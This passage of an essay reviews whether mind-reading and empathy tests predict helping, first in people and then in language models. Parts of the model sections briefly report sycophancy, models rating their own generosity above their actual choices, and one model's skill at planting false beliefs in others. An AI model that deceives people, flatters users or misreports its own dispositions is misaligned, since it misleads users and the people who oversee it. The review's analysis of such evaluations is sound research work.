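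Differences in effort could also explain the result. The stingiest students had the most variable RMET scores, with some as low as 17 or 18. All the students earned $10 for the online survey, however well they did. Someone who was there only for the money had reason to hurry through the photographs and then keep the $10 in the game. The RMET would then have predicted giving because both reflected how much the student cared about the task or the people involved, even if face-reading played no part. Ridinger and McBride's experiment, in which payment changed RMET scores, makes this explanation more plausible.

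In the ultimatum game, RMET scores did not predict the size of offers (the correlation was about −.06, with an interval from −.29 to .18). This fits poorly with the view that the RMET measures a general skill at reading people, because the ultimatum game rewards that skill. Responders accepted every offer of $4 or $5 but only about half of the $3 offers, so a player who could predict this and wanted to maximize their earnings would have offered $4. The students who offered $4 averaged 27.0 on the RMET, compared with 26.8 for those who offered $5.

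### Predicting what other people will do

A theory-of-mind test can ask people to predict choices instead of naming expressions. For *In Others' Shoes*, Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2014) had 116 students in Germany play both roles in the ultimatum game and divide money in a dictator game. The students then stated how likely a randomly chosen participant was to make each possible choice, and earned more for accurate predictions. They had also taken several empathy tests.

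In a study by Artinger and colleagues, empathy scores did not explain how much students gave. Students who divided money fairly predicted other people's choices more accurately, but the researchers concluded that people could use theory of mind for either selfish or prosocial goals. For example, a selfish player in the ultimatum game profits from knowing the smallest offer the other player will accept.

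Fair-minded students' greater accuracy need not mean that they had more insight. If people assume that others behave as they do, and most participants give something, generous people will be right more often without working out what others will do. The early "empathy" tests that Cronbach and Meehl criticised had the same flaw.

### Feeling, understanding and donating in the same task

Studies of empathy and studies of theory of mind usually have different participants and different measures of helping, which makes their correlations hard to compare. *Gender differences in empathy, compassion, and prosocial donations* avoids this by using an extended version of the EmpaToM video task. After each video, 226 adults gave the usual ratings, answered the usual question about the speaker's thoughts or the facts, and then stated how much they were willing to donate to a related charity. The correlations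 with the average donation were:

| Measure | Everyone | Women (101) | Men (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | .33 | .35 | .25 |
| Sharing the speaker's distress | .17 | .06 | .22 |
| Accuracy about the speaker's thoughts | .00 | .23 | −.21 |
| Accuracy about the facts | .06 | .14 | −.03 |

(The paper prints the correlations for shared distress as negative, because a lower rating meant that the participant felt worse.)

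Compassion predicted donations (.33), but understanding the speaker did not (.00). The 95% confidence interval for the latter runs from −.13 to .13, which excludes a relation as strong as the one Lang and colleagues found, at least for this task. However, people rated their compassion moments before they chose a donation, so some may have given more to be consistent with their ratings. The theory-of-mind questions did not create this pressure, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

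The zero correlation also combines opposite results for women and men. Women who understood the speakers better offered more money, while men who did so offered less. Chance would not easily explain the difference between the two correlations, but the researchers had not predicted it and noticed it after calculating many correlations. When they adjusted for age, education and factual accuracy, the relation remained statistically significant for women but not for men. They say the finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

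Lehmann, Böckler and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of video task in *Empathy and correct mental state inferences both promote prosociality* and found that their 94 participants were more willing to help a speaker when they had correctly worked out what the speaker was thinking. Participants were asked how willing they were to help, so nobody had to give anything up. The result does not necessarily contradict the .00, because the analysis compared how the same people responded to different speakers. Ben may be more willing to help Ana on days when he has understood her, without being more helpful than colleagues who understand people less well. Momentary empathy similarly predicted prosocial acts better than people's general scores did.

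### Bullies and the children who stop them

In the late 1990s, researchers proposed that a bully may need good mind-reading to know which insult will hurt most or how to turn a group against someone. Many psychologists had long assumed that bullies were bad at understanding other minds, which is what we would expect if that understanding made people kind.

Imuta, Song and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates*, pooled 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents. The table gives average correlations for four of the roles children take in bullying. Affective theory of mind here means working out what others feel, and cognitive theory of mind means working out what they think or intend.

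| Role | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy | Affective theory of mind | Cognitive theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullies | −.18 | −.14 | −.04 | .00 |
| Followers, who join in or cheer | −.22 | −.11 | .07 | .08 |
| Defenders, who help the victim | .26 | .18 | .26 | .24 |
| Outsiders, who stay out of it | −.04 | .00 | .10 | .15 |

None of the theory-of-mind correlations for bullies, followers or outsiders is reliably different from zero. On average, bullies therefore seem to understand other people about as well as their classmates do, and neither the clumsy bully nor the skilled manipulator seems typical. Imuta and colleagues suggest that some bullies could be socially skilled while others misread people's intentions, so that the two groups cancel each other out in the average.

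The outsiders resemble Tomas, who feels for Ana but does nothing. Their average scores for both empathy and theory of mind were ordinary. Imuta and colleagues suggest other reasons for staying out of it, such as not being close to the victim or doubting their ability to intervene.

The contrast between empathy and theory of mind is less clear than it looks in the table. All the studies measured empathy with questionnaires and theory of mind with performance tests, so the reviewers could not separate the effect of the attribute from that of the method. Cognitive empathy and affective theory of mind have nearly the same definition, yet bullying correlated at −.14 with cognitive empathy, measured by questionnaire, and at −.04 with affective theory of mind, measured by test. Imuta and colleagues think the questionnaires may reflect how motivated children are to understand others, which fits Murphy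 and Lilienfeld's finding that self-ratings are almost unrelated to skill.

Who reported the bullying also mattered. Across all the measures of empathy and theory of mind, the average correlation with bullying was −.17 when children reported their own bullying but only −.07 when their classmates reported it. This may be because children who admit to bullying are also frank about not caring how others feel.

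The results for defenders are the best evidence for mind-reading tests. Performance tests correlated with defending at .25, as did questionnaires, and the performance-test correlation can't be the result of two questionnaires sharing a method. Standing up to a bully can also be risky, so it is better evidence of a prosocial disposition than giving away a sticker. Popularity might still explain some of the correlation, because children who understand others well tend to be popular, and popular children can confront a bully more safely.

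### Psychopathic traits

People high in psychopathic traits, who tend to be callous, manipulative and impulsive, do slightly worse than other people on theory-of-mind tests, so a high score is not a warning sign of those traits. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found a correlation of −.13 between psychopathic traits and performance. The correlation was also −.13 for the RMET alone, and −.11 for stricter tasks, which require people to separate their own view from someone else's.

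The correlation was slightly stronger for callous and manipulative traits than for impulsive and antisocial ones, contrary to the popular image of the cunning psychopath. When Song and colleagues adjusted their estimate for studies possibly missing from the published record, the correlation became slightly stronger (−.16).

A correlation of −.13 is far too weak for a high RMET score to offer reassurance about someone's psychopathic traits. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 41% of the people in the top tenth on the RMET are above average in those traits. The small deficit may reflect willingness as much as ability, as the brain-imaging research on psychopaths suggests, because someone who isn't interested in other people may not try very hard on a test about them.

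### Teaching children about minds

Training experiments can show whether better mind-reading changes behaviour. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues studied three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. Some learned about mental states, such as what people know and believe, and others learned about physical concepts. The first group began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. The researchers argued, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, that the children were applying what they had learned to a new problem rather than repeating what they had memorised.

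The children told these minor lies in a game of hide-and-seek with an experimenter, where they kept more stickers if they misled her about where a sticker was. The experiment shows that understanding false beliefs lets a child create one for personal gain, but not that the training made the children less kind.

Similar training can also lead children to lie out of kindness. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, gave nine- and ten-year-olds in China a disappointing present and asked whether they liked it. They selected 66 children who had told the truth and randomly assigned 32 to four lessons about stories involving misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes. The other 34 discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks after the lessons, the first group was more likely to spare the giver's feelings by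 saying they liked a disappointing present, but six months later the difference had gone.

Each group in this experiment had its lessons together under a single student teacher, so even with random assignment, one teacher's manner or the mood of one group could account for some of the difference.

The two experiments suggest that children use the same kind of knowledge for whatever purpose the situation offers. In hide-and-seek they could lie to win a sticker, and with the present they could lie to avoid hurting someone. Gao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found theory of mind was about equally related to kind and antisocial lies. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of 109 Chinese preschoolers, found that children who understood false beliefs were also more likely to lie to win something for somebody else.

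It is less certain which part of theory of mind matters. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 children three times over about eight months. Children's understanding that people want and know different things predicted later lying, but their understanding of false beliefs did not.

### Ability, motive and the positive correlations

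These results best fit the view that mind-reading ability gives people more options, and that their motives largely determine how they use it. Ruth uses her understanding of Ana against her, whereas Ben could use his to find a tactful way to offer help.

The positive correlations in children may arise even if ability is neutral, because most people are reasonably well disposed towards others. Suppose half of a group reads people well and notices a colleague's distress 80% of the time, while the other half notices it 50% of the time. Nobody can help without noticing, and 70% of the people in each half are willing to help when they notice. Then 56% of the good readers help, compared with 35% of the poor ones, which is a correlation of .21. This is about the size of the correlations in children, although ability has no effect on willingness in this example. If only 10% of people were willing,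 the correlation would fall to .06.

The same reasoning implies that ability should help people who want to do harm. If the unwilling 30% took advantage of every colleague whose distress they noticed, mind-reading would correlate at about .11 with exploitation. The evidence for this is weaker. Findings on lying fit this prediction, but bullies had only average scores, and people with psychopathic traits scored slightly below average. So there is better evidence that understanding others does not prevent cruelty than that it makes cruel people more effective.

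Lang and colleagues' result does not fit well either. People don't need to read faces to know that a stranger would like some of the $10, so skill at reading them should make little difference in a dictator game. If the correlation is real, it may be because people who care about others pay more attention to faces throughout their lives and become better at reading them. Caring would then lead to both higher scores and larger gifts. The same could be true of children who defend victims.

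This reading may also explain too much, because someone who can choose the motive after seeing the result can account for a positive, negative or zero correlation. To test it, researchers would have to measure ability and concern separately in the same people, then check whether ability predicts helping mainly among those who care. They should also include an opportunity to exploit someone, to see whether ability predicts exploitation among those who don't care. The opposite results for women and men in the video study hint at such a pattern, since the women reported more compassion. However, the researchers tested whether the relation depended on sex, not on compassion.

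The care-home charity should therefore establish whether people are willing to help before it uses their test scores. In the invented example, ability correlates at .31 with helping among people who are all willing to help. Once the charity has watched its volunteers turn up on unpopular Sundays for three months, it could reasonably use a sound test of understanding to choose who visits a resident who hides her distress. If it gave the test to applicants it knew nothing about, it would also select people like Ruth.

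## Giving the same tests to language models

Researchers mark a language model's answers to these tests with the same key they use for people, so the scores look comparable. But everything psychologists know about what the scores mean comes from testing people. A model might get the same score in a different way, and its score would then be evidence of something else.

### Scores above the human average

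GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, can process images as well as text, so it can take the RMET. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) gave it the original and multiracial versions of the test in February 2025 and compared the results with existing data from thousands of people. (The abstract has "models" in the plural, but they tested only GPT-4o.) In half of the runs, they first showed the model ten pictures with the right answers, so the table below uses only the other half.

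Schlegel and colleagues ran six models ten times each on five emotional-intelligence tests in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

| Test | Task | Models | People | Human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMET | Pick a word for a pair of eyes | 89% | 71% | 17,680 people |
| Multiracial RMET | The same, with newer photographs | 81% | 62% | 9,295 people |
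| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone with a problem | 78% | 52% | 112 students |
| STEU | Say what someone most likely feels | 78% | 60% | 200 students |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% | 180 online workers |
| GECo, regulation | Choose helpful thoughts about a setback at work | 86% | 56% | 149 students and staff |
| GECo, management | Choose how to deal with a colleague's emotion | 75% | 45% | 149 students and staff |

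GPT-4o's average RMET score matches that of a person at the 95th percentile, and its score on the multiracial version is just above the 90th. Akben and colleagues conclude that it outperforms people at every level of skill, because even its 97th-percentile runs beat 97th-percentile people. But all the runs come from one model, so its best run is mostly due to luck, whereas the people with the top scores may be more skilled than the rest. Some people also got every RMET item right, which no run did.

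The human averages depend a lot on who took the test. Schlegel and colleagues took their human averages from the original validation studies. When they later gave the same five tests (two of them in a shorter form) to 467 people online, the average was 62%. A weak comparison group can make a model look impressive. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, report that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat humans on the Strange Stories with perfect scores, but their highest-scoring human group was British eight-year-olds, and adults average 87% on the test.

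### Faux pas and the tests that followed

A model's total score across theory-of-mind tests can be misleading. An early study, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), gave five written tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories, and matched them on false beliefs, where nearly everyone got everything right. It did much worse than people on faux pas, while LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three models on most of the other tests, did better than people.

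In one faux pas story, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, and Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. The GPT models usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, which is strictly true but earns no points. Only two of their 349 answers said that the character did know. When the researchers asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, so its low score on the original question didn't reflect a failure to infer what the characters knew. LLaMA2-70B's high score turned out not to reflect sound inference, possibly because the model tended to say that characters were ignorant whether they were or not.

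Newer models do better on false beliefs. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models judged how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. People who know where the object really is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 did not show this bias, giving roughly 100% to the container where the character had left the object and 0% to the one where it now was. GPT-4o's answers were erratic. Faux pas may still be harder. In one set of scores in *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 got 73 on faux pas stories, its lowest result, and 91 on hints. GPT-5 is no longer the newest model, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

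### Items the models may have seen

Psychologists have published many of these tests in full, often with the answers, so a model's training text may include them. The model could then recall an answer without working it out. This problem, known as contamination, is the first thing to suspect when a model scores high.

The evidence is mostly against GPT-4o having memorised the answers to the eyes tests. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, point out that the model's training data ended in October 2023 and that the multiracial test first appeared online in April 2024. Akben and colleagues found that GPT-4o outscored people by 18 points on the old test and by 19 on the new one. If it had memorised the old answers, its lead should have been smaller on the new test. This argument doesn't apply to later models, which may have seen both tests.

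The emotional-intelligence scores can also be used to check for memorisation. Anyone can download the STEM and STEU items, but those of the GECo regulation test are protected by copyright. The models outscored people by 26 points on the STEM, 18 on the STEU and 30 on the GECo test. Memorisation would predict a smaller lead on the GECo test than on the other two, although copyright doesn't guarantee that its items stayed out of the training data.

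For their 2024 tests, Strachan and colleagues wrote new items with the same logic as the published ones but different content. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old, so it was probably not repeating memorized answers to particular stories. It could still have learned the general pattern, in which someone leaves, an object is moved and the right answer is always the old location.

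### Small changes to familiar stories

Suppose Ben moves Ana's phone from a drawer to a glass jar on her desk while she is out, and the test asks where she will look for it when she returns. She will see the phone as soon as she comes back, so "in the drawer" is wrong. A test-taker who relies on the story's familiar plot, rather than working out what Ana can see, will still give that answer.

In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman challenged Michal Kosinski's claim that theory of mind had emerged in models such as GPT-3.5. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues report in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that the models' accuracy fell sharply when Ullman made small changes that broke the logic of the task. His result became the standard reply to high scores on false-belief tests.

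The reply depends on people finding the altered stories easy. Strachan and colleagues tested this with 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did poorly, as Ullman had found. Failing an altered story therefore doesn't prove that the test-taker lacks a theory of mind, unless we are willing to say the same of many people. The reason for a failure is also unclear, since someone may track Ana's beliefs correctly but forget that glass is transparent.

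Researchers have since built harder tests. ExploreToM, a program described by van Duijn and colleagues, searches for stories that are difficult for models, and GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on them. Training a model on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 points. The gain could mean that models had lacked practice, or that the trained model learned patterns in how the program writes stories. Gong and colleagues (2026), whom van Duijn and colleagues cite, found that accuracy on several theory-of-mind benchmarks tended to fall as models reasoned for longer.

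Models can also take their answers from the wording of a test. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) compared how models completed sentences such as "Ana thinks the phone is in the…" and "Ana looks for the phone in the…". The word "thinks" made models more likely to name the old location, even when the character had watched the object move. People often write that someone "thinks" something when it is false, so the models may have learned to treat the verb as a sign that the belief is false. These were small, openly available models, and the effect may be weaker in the best ones. GPT-5's near-perfect result doesn't show whether it is, because the researchers who tested it varied names, colours and objects but did not make the containers transparent.

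Stricter scoring would reveal some lucky answers. *CoMMET* (2026) counts a story as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get about 59% of five-question stories right on average.

### Matching the majority

Because a vote decided the RMET's key, a high score means agreeing with most people. One of Akben and colleagues' results illustrates this, although they interpret it differently. They formed random groups of 5 to 90 people and took each group's most popular answer as its choice. The groups chose the keyed answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for groups of separate GPT-4o runs. The researchers attribute the difference to the wisdom of crowds, in which different people's errors cancel out.

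But crowds would do this well even if the keyed answers were wrong about what the people in the photographs felt. Suppose half of all people choose the keyed word for a photograph, and 25%, 15% and 10% choose the other three. One person then has a 50% chance of scoring the point, while a group of 90 that gives its most common answer has a chance of more than 99%. On the multiracial version, where the key also depends on what an actor was trying to show, human groups chose the keyed answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o.

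Developers train language models to predict what people write, including the words they use for different expressions and situations. This is a good way to learn which answer most people would give. GPT-4o's RMET score may therefore measure how well it predicts the word a typical English speaker would choose. That skill could be useful in everyday life because typical judgments are often right, but it could lead to confident mistakes about someone whose face doesn't show feelings in the typical way.

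The emotional-intelligence tests use a different kind of answer key, based on expert judgment or on theories of emotion and conflict. The models' training data presumably includes a lot of writing about these theories. The models' high scores show that their answers agree with psychologists' views about handling emotions, as Schlegel and colleagues claim.

### Whether the items work in the same way

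A fair comparison between people and models requires measurement invariance. The usual check compares individuals of similar overall ability from each population. This is difficult with models because 100 runs of GPT-4o are more like one person taking the test 100 times than like 100 people. Differences between the runs are mostly noise, so they can't show which items measure the same ability.

Schlegel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether models solve test items the way people do. They compared how often people and models solved each of 105 items and found a correlation of .46. Items that were easy for people tended to be easy for models, but difficulty for people accounted for only about 21% of the variation in difficulty for models. The six models agreed with one another much more closely, with a coefficient of .88. Chance and ceiling effects could have lowered the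 .46, so it doesn't prove that models use a different process.

Williams and Rosman report that on another test with photographs of eyes, Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised anger 81% of the time but happiness only 6%. Students in Milan scored between 63% and 70% on each of the six emotions. The test has few photographs of each emotion, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, we would not expect anyone who can recognise angry eyes to be almost unable to recognise happy ones, and an average over the six emotions would hide this difference.

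The clearest evidence that GPT-4o processes faces differently from people comes from turning the pictures upside down. People find inverted faces harder to read, and in the eyes study by Strachan and colleagues, their accuracy on the RMET fell by about 15%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 50%, from above the human level to below it. On the multiracial version, its accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, so something in the pictures must have been leading it to wrong answers.

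The researchers then examined which wrong words people and GPT-4o chose. When people misread a *threatening* face, they tended to choose *angry*, whether the face was upright or inverted. GPT-4o made the same mistake with upright faces, but with inverted ones it systematically chose *scared*, the mistake people made least. Its errors were also far more consistent than people's, even when the researchers selected groups of people who were as accurate as the model. Someone who asks GPT-4o the same question ten times may therefore get the same wrong answer each time and mistake that consistency for confidence.

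GPT-4o's mistakes on upright faces resembled people's, so the study doesn't show that the model does something wholly alien. Strachan and colleagues think it did worse than chance on inverted faces because it had seen far more upright ones in training. But a test score is useful partly because it helps predict performance outside the test. A person who reads upright faces well can usually make some sense of inverted ones, and nobody could have inferred GPT-4o's failure on inverted faces from its upright score. GPT-4o was also more accurate with White faces than with others, a difference that did not appear in the human sample.

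### Predicting what others think and acting on it

All the tests described so far ask the model about somebody's mental state. In a 2024 position paper, Riemer and colleagues argue that theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because most of them do only this. As van Duijn and colleagues summarise the paper, Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent thinks or will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction.

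Their example is a game of rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock. A person who notices this will predict rock and play paper. A model may correctly predict rock but then play scissors, so it would get full marks on a benchmark of predictions while losing every round. Akata and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-4 play a game in which two players do best by taking turns getting their preferred outcome. GPT-4 could describe this solution when asked, but didn't use it while playing.

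People also fail to act on what they know, as Tomas did at Ana's meeting, but he lacked the will to act. The model in the example is supposed to be trying to win, so its failure raises doubts about the ability itself, or at least about whether the model can use it without being asked.

Researchers have since built tests in which the model has to do something. In Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, two copies of a model must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each has a profession. Suppose one is a nurse, the other is a baker, and the words are *syringe*, *oven*, *gloves* and *house*. The best choice depends on who knows what:

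- If both know each other's profession, they should choose *gloves*, which has some connection with both.
- If the nurse knows about the baker but the baker doesn't know about the nurse, they should choose *oven*. The baker has no reason to think of anything else, and the nurse can work that out.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose *house*, the common word that has nothing to do with either.

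Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word one time in 16. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so nearly every time in the first two situations. It did poorly in the third unless the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time in the second situation, often because the informed player did not account for its partner's lack of information.

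This is good evidence that at least one recent model can act on what another player knows. It is weaker evidence of a general gap between the best models and the rest, because the other models were much smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the ten scenarios, which may have helped it find the expected words.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) goes beyond coordination and tests whether test-takers can use an understanding of beliefs to change them. They have to plan and carry out actions that will give someone else a particular belief. The published differences between test-takers imply success rates on the false-belief tasks of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, never succeeded.

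Models do worse on other interactive tests. Van Duijn and colleagues describe Decrypto, a word-guessing game from 2025, in which models did worse than people and even than a simple program based on word associations. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compares nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those that excelled at recognising emotions often failed to respond with consistent empathy over a conversation.

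### The case that models have the ability

A model can have theory of mind without working out others' thoughts and feelings the way humans do, just as a pocket calculator can add without doing it the way a child does. If a model gives the right answers about new people in new situations, and acts on those answers when needed, it is hard to see what else the ability could consist of.

Much of the evidence now meets that standard. GPT-4 handled new stories as well as published ones. GPT-5 tracks false beliefs without the bias that people show, and Gemini 3.1 Pro can take account of a partner's ignorance. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five emotional-intelligence tests, and on average people found them as difficult as the originals. Raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original. Someone who had only memorised the answers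 could not easily write such tests. Their quality was uneven, though, and the new STEU had an internal consistency of only .11, compared with .41 for the original.

The main objection is that a model using a different process from people will fail in different places, as with inverted faces, misleading verbs and overlong reasoning. Nobody has shown that the same process produces GPT-4o's RMET score and a person's, which matters if validity is causal, as Borsboom and colleagues hold. But people's mind-reading also fails in places, as it did among the 757 people who took the altered stories. These failures are a reason not to assume that a high score will carry over to an untested situation, but they don't show that models lack the ability where they repeatedly succeed. The best models probably can work out what people think and feel in written stories, though it is still an open question whether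 they can do so from images and in long conversations.

These results don't show what a model will do with its understanding. That includes results on the GECo management test, even though it asks what the test-taker would most likely do. In one item, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before an important meeting, and the options range from telling him that the meeting can't wait to cancelling it and having coffee with him. The test's designers made each of five strategies, including avoidance and competition, the right answer to four of the 20 items, so someone who always gave way to the other person would score 20%. The models averaged 75%, so they must have varied their strategy to suit the situation.

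Questionnaires about feelings are also weak measures of a model's prosocial disposition. Williams and Rosman gave 11 models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which psychology students average about 44 points. GPT-4o scored 14, and five other models scored zero. The researchers conclude that models have less affective empathy than people. It seems more likely that many of the models were declining to claim human feelings, as developers often train them to do. A developer could presumably raise the score by training a model to describe itself as tender-hearted, so neither a low score nor a high one is good evidence of whether a model is callous or caring.

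GPT-5 would get the same score for its skill at giving people false beliefs whether that skill helped to keep a birthday party secret or to cheat a pensioner out of her savings.

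## Testing whether social scores predict a language model's conduct

To find out whether GPT-5's skill with false beliefs goes with good or bad conduct, researchers could give many models a test, record how each one behaves, and correlate the two, much as psychologists do with people. So far, they have mostly correlated models' behavior with their descriptions of themselves rather than with their scores on mind-reading tests. They have also tested whether a model behaves differently after they prompt it to think about other minds or train it to sound warm.

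### Claimed and chosen altruism

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports three tests of 24 models from nine providers. In the first test, the models sorted 32 words, such as *generous*, *caring*, *greedy* and *callous*, under "self-interest" or "other-interest". The score is the share of positive words put under other-interest plus the share of negative words put under self-interest, minus 1. Random sorting gives 0 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models averaged .87.

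Andric adapted this test from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair ideas. Models have no meaningful reaction times, so the adapted version can score only how they sort the ideas. A model can sort them well just by knowing that a generous person gives to others, so the test may measure little more than vocabulary.

The second test had 17 dilemmas, each with one selfish and one generous option, and each model answered every dilemma three times. In one, the model chose whether a friend should keep $100 or donate all of it. In another, it chose whether a friend should relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move. The models chose the generous option 65.6% of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 48% for Mistral Nemo to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the third test, the models rated 15 statements about their own habits from 1 to 7, such as a statement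 that they usually encourage users to do small favours. The average self-rating, converted to a percentage, was 77.5%.

Word-sorting scores correlated at .22 with choices (*p* = .29), from which Andric concludes that implicit associations do not predict behaviour. But 24 models are too few to establish that. To get a 95% confidence interval, we convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly bell-shaped:

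*z* = ½ ln((1 + .22) / (1 − .22)) = .22

The standard error is 1/√(24 − 3), or .218, so the interval on this scale runs from −.20 to .65. Converted back to correlations, it runs from about −.20 to .57. The true relation could be slightly negative or much stronger than any pooled correlation between empathy scores and helping in people.

The models' self-ratings correlated at .36 with their choices (interval −.04 to .66). Andric counts this as no reliable link, although the estimate is higher than the .27 that Binder and colleagues found between people's self-reported help-giving and their sharing. The models' correlation is also sensitive to individual models. Recalculated from the published scores, it falls to .24 without gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, and rises to .44 without Grok 4 Fast.

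The evidence that models overrate themselves is stronger. Self-ratings exceeded the rate of generous choices by an average of 11.9 points (interval 7.1 to 16.7), and the gap was more than five points for 18 of the 24 models. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself at 89% but choosing generously 56% of the time. The size of these gaps depends on treating the two percentages as comparable. A model that gives the equivalent of 6 out of 7 on every statement scores 83%, but that score is not a prediction that it would tell a friend to give away the whole $100 in 83% of cases.

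Seventeen dilemmas may also be too few to tell the models apart. Suppose every model had the same 65.6% chance of choosing the generous option in each dilemma and gave the same answer all three times. Chance alone would then give the models' scores a standard deviation of about 11.5 points, more than the actual 8.8. The chance figure would be smaller if nearly all the models agreed on some dilemmas. No test can predict differences in altruism between the models if they barely differ.

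### Whether a choice in text is conduct

The $100 and the free Saturday in these dilemmas are hypothetical, so the model's choice neither helps anyone nor requires the model to give anything up. Andric told the models that they were advising a friend, so any sacrifice would be the friend's. The models could answer only "A" or "B". In a pilot that also offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time, so Andric removed it to find differences. In one dilemma, the options are to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. Andric counted waiting as the selfish choice, although lifeguards commonly advise untrained people not to swim out.

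The dilemmas are a weak measure by the standards for choosing a measure of conduct in people. They resemble the games in which most of Binder and colleagues' participants shared imaginary money with players who did not exist. The best defence is that giving advice is a large part of what language models do, and their advice can affect other people, since a user who follows it may help the neighbour move. The dilemmas are therefore a reasonable, if crude, test of what models recommend, but they don't show what a model would do with a task of its own, just as telling friends to donate doesn't show that a person donates.

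*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defines empathy in action as the willingness to sacrifice task efficiency to address human needs. In each of three small models, Cadile found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished empathic from unempathic text almost perfectly. The strength of this pattern correlated with scores for empathic behaviour at .71 in Phi-3, but at only −.06 and .18 in the other two models. A model can evidently represent the difference between empathic and unempathic behaviour even when the strength of that pattern doesn't predict how it will behave.

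### Empathy questionnaires turned into advice

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) is the study most closely related to empathy among those that compare questionnaires with behaviour. The researchers took statements from the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the Empathy Quotient and two other empathy questionnaires, as well as questionnaires on assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotion regulation. They rewrote each statement as a tendency in giving advice. For example, a statement about trying to put yourself in the shoes of someone who has upset you became a recommendation that other people try this. They dropped statements that could not become advice, such as being able to tell when people are lying.

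A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. After three people checked every dilemma, 2,262 remained. Ten people chose the better action in each. The researchers gave the dilemmas to 25 models, which answered in their own words, and used another model to classify the answers.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-ratings with their advice on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people agreed. They used only these dilemmas because, when nearly everyone agrees, a model may recommend the obvious answer whatever its general tendency. Even so, a model's self-rating on a trait often failed to predict whether it would recommend actions that fit the trait more often than other models did. Every model rated itself below the midpoint of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive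 action more than half the time.

The models may have differed too little for self-ratings to predict much. Even when people were evenly divided on a dilemma, a typical model gave the same recommendation in more than 90% of its answers, and models from ten different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. Like Andric's study, this one is limited because it measures what models tell other people to do. But it tests empathy items against those recommendations instead of more questionnaire answers, and the items predicted the recommendations poorly.

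### Broad traits and specific intentions

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits, then tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (going along with a user's opinion). The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the models' self-descriptions more stable. It also made the traits correlate much as they do in people, so models that described themselves as conscientious also reported more self-control.

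These tidy profiles did little to predict behaviour. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, but only 52% of those went in the direction that research on people would predict, when chance would give 50%. Agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic, but when the researchers told models to be agreeable, the models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply and their sycophancy did not increase.

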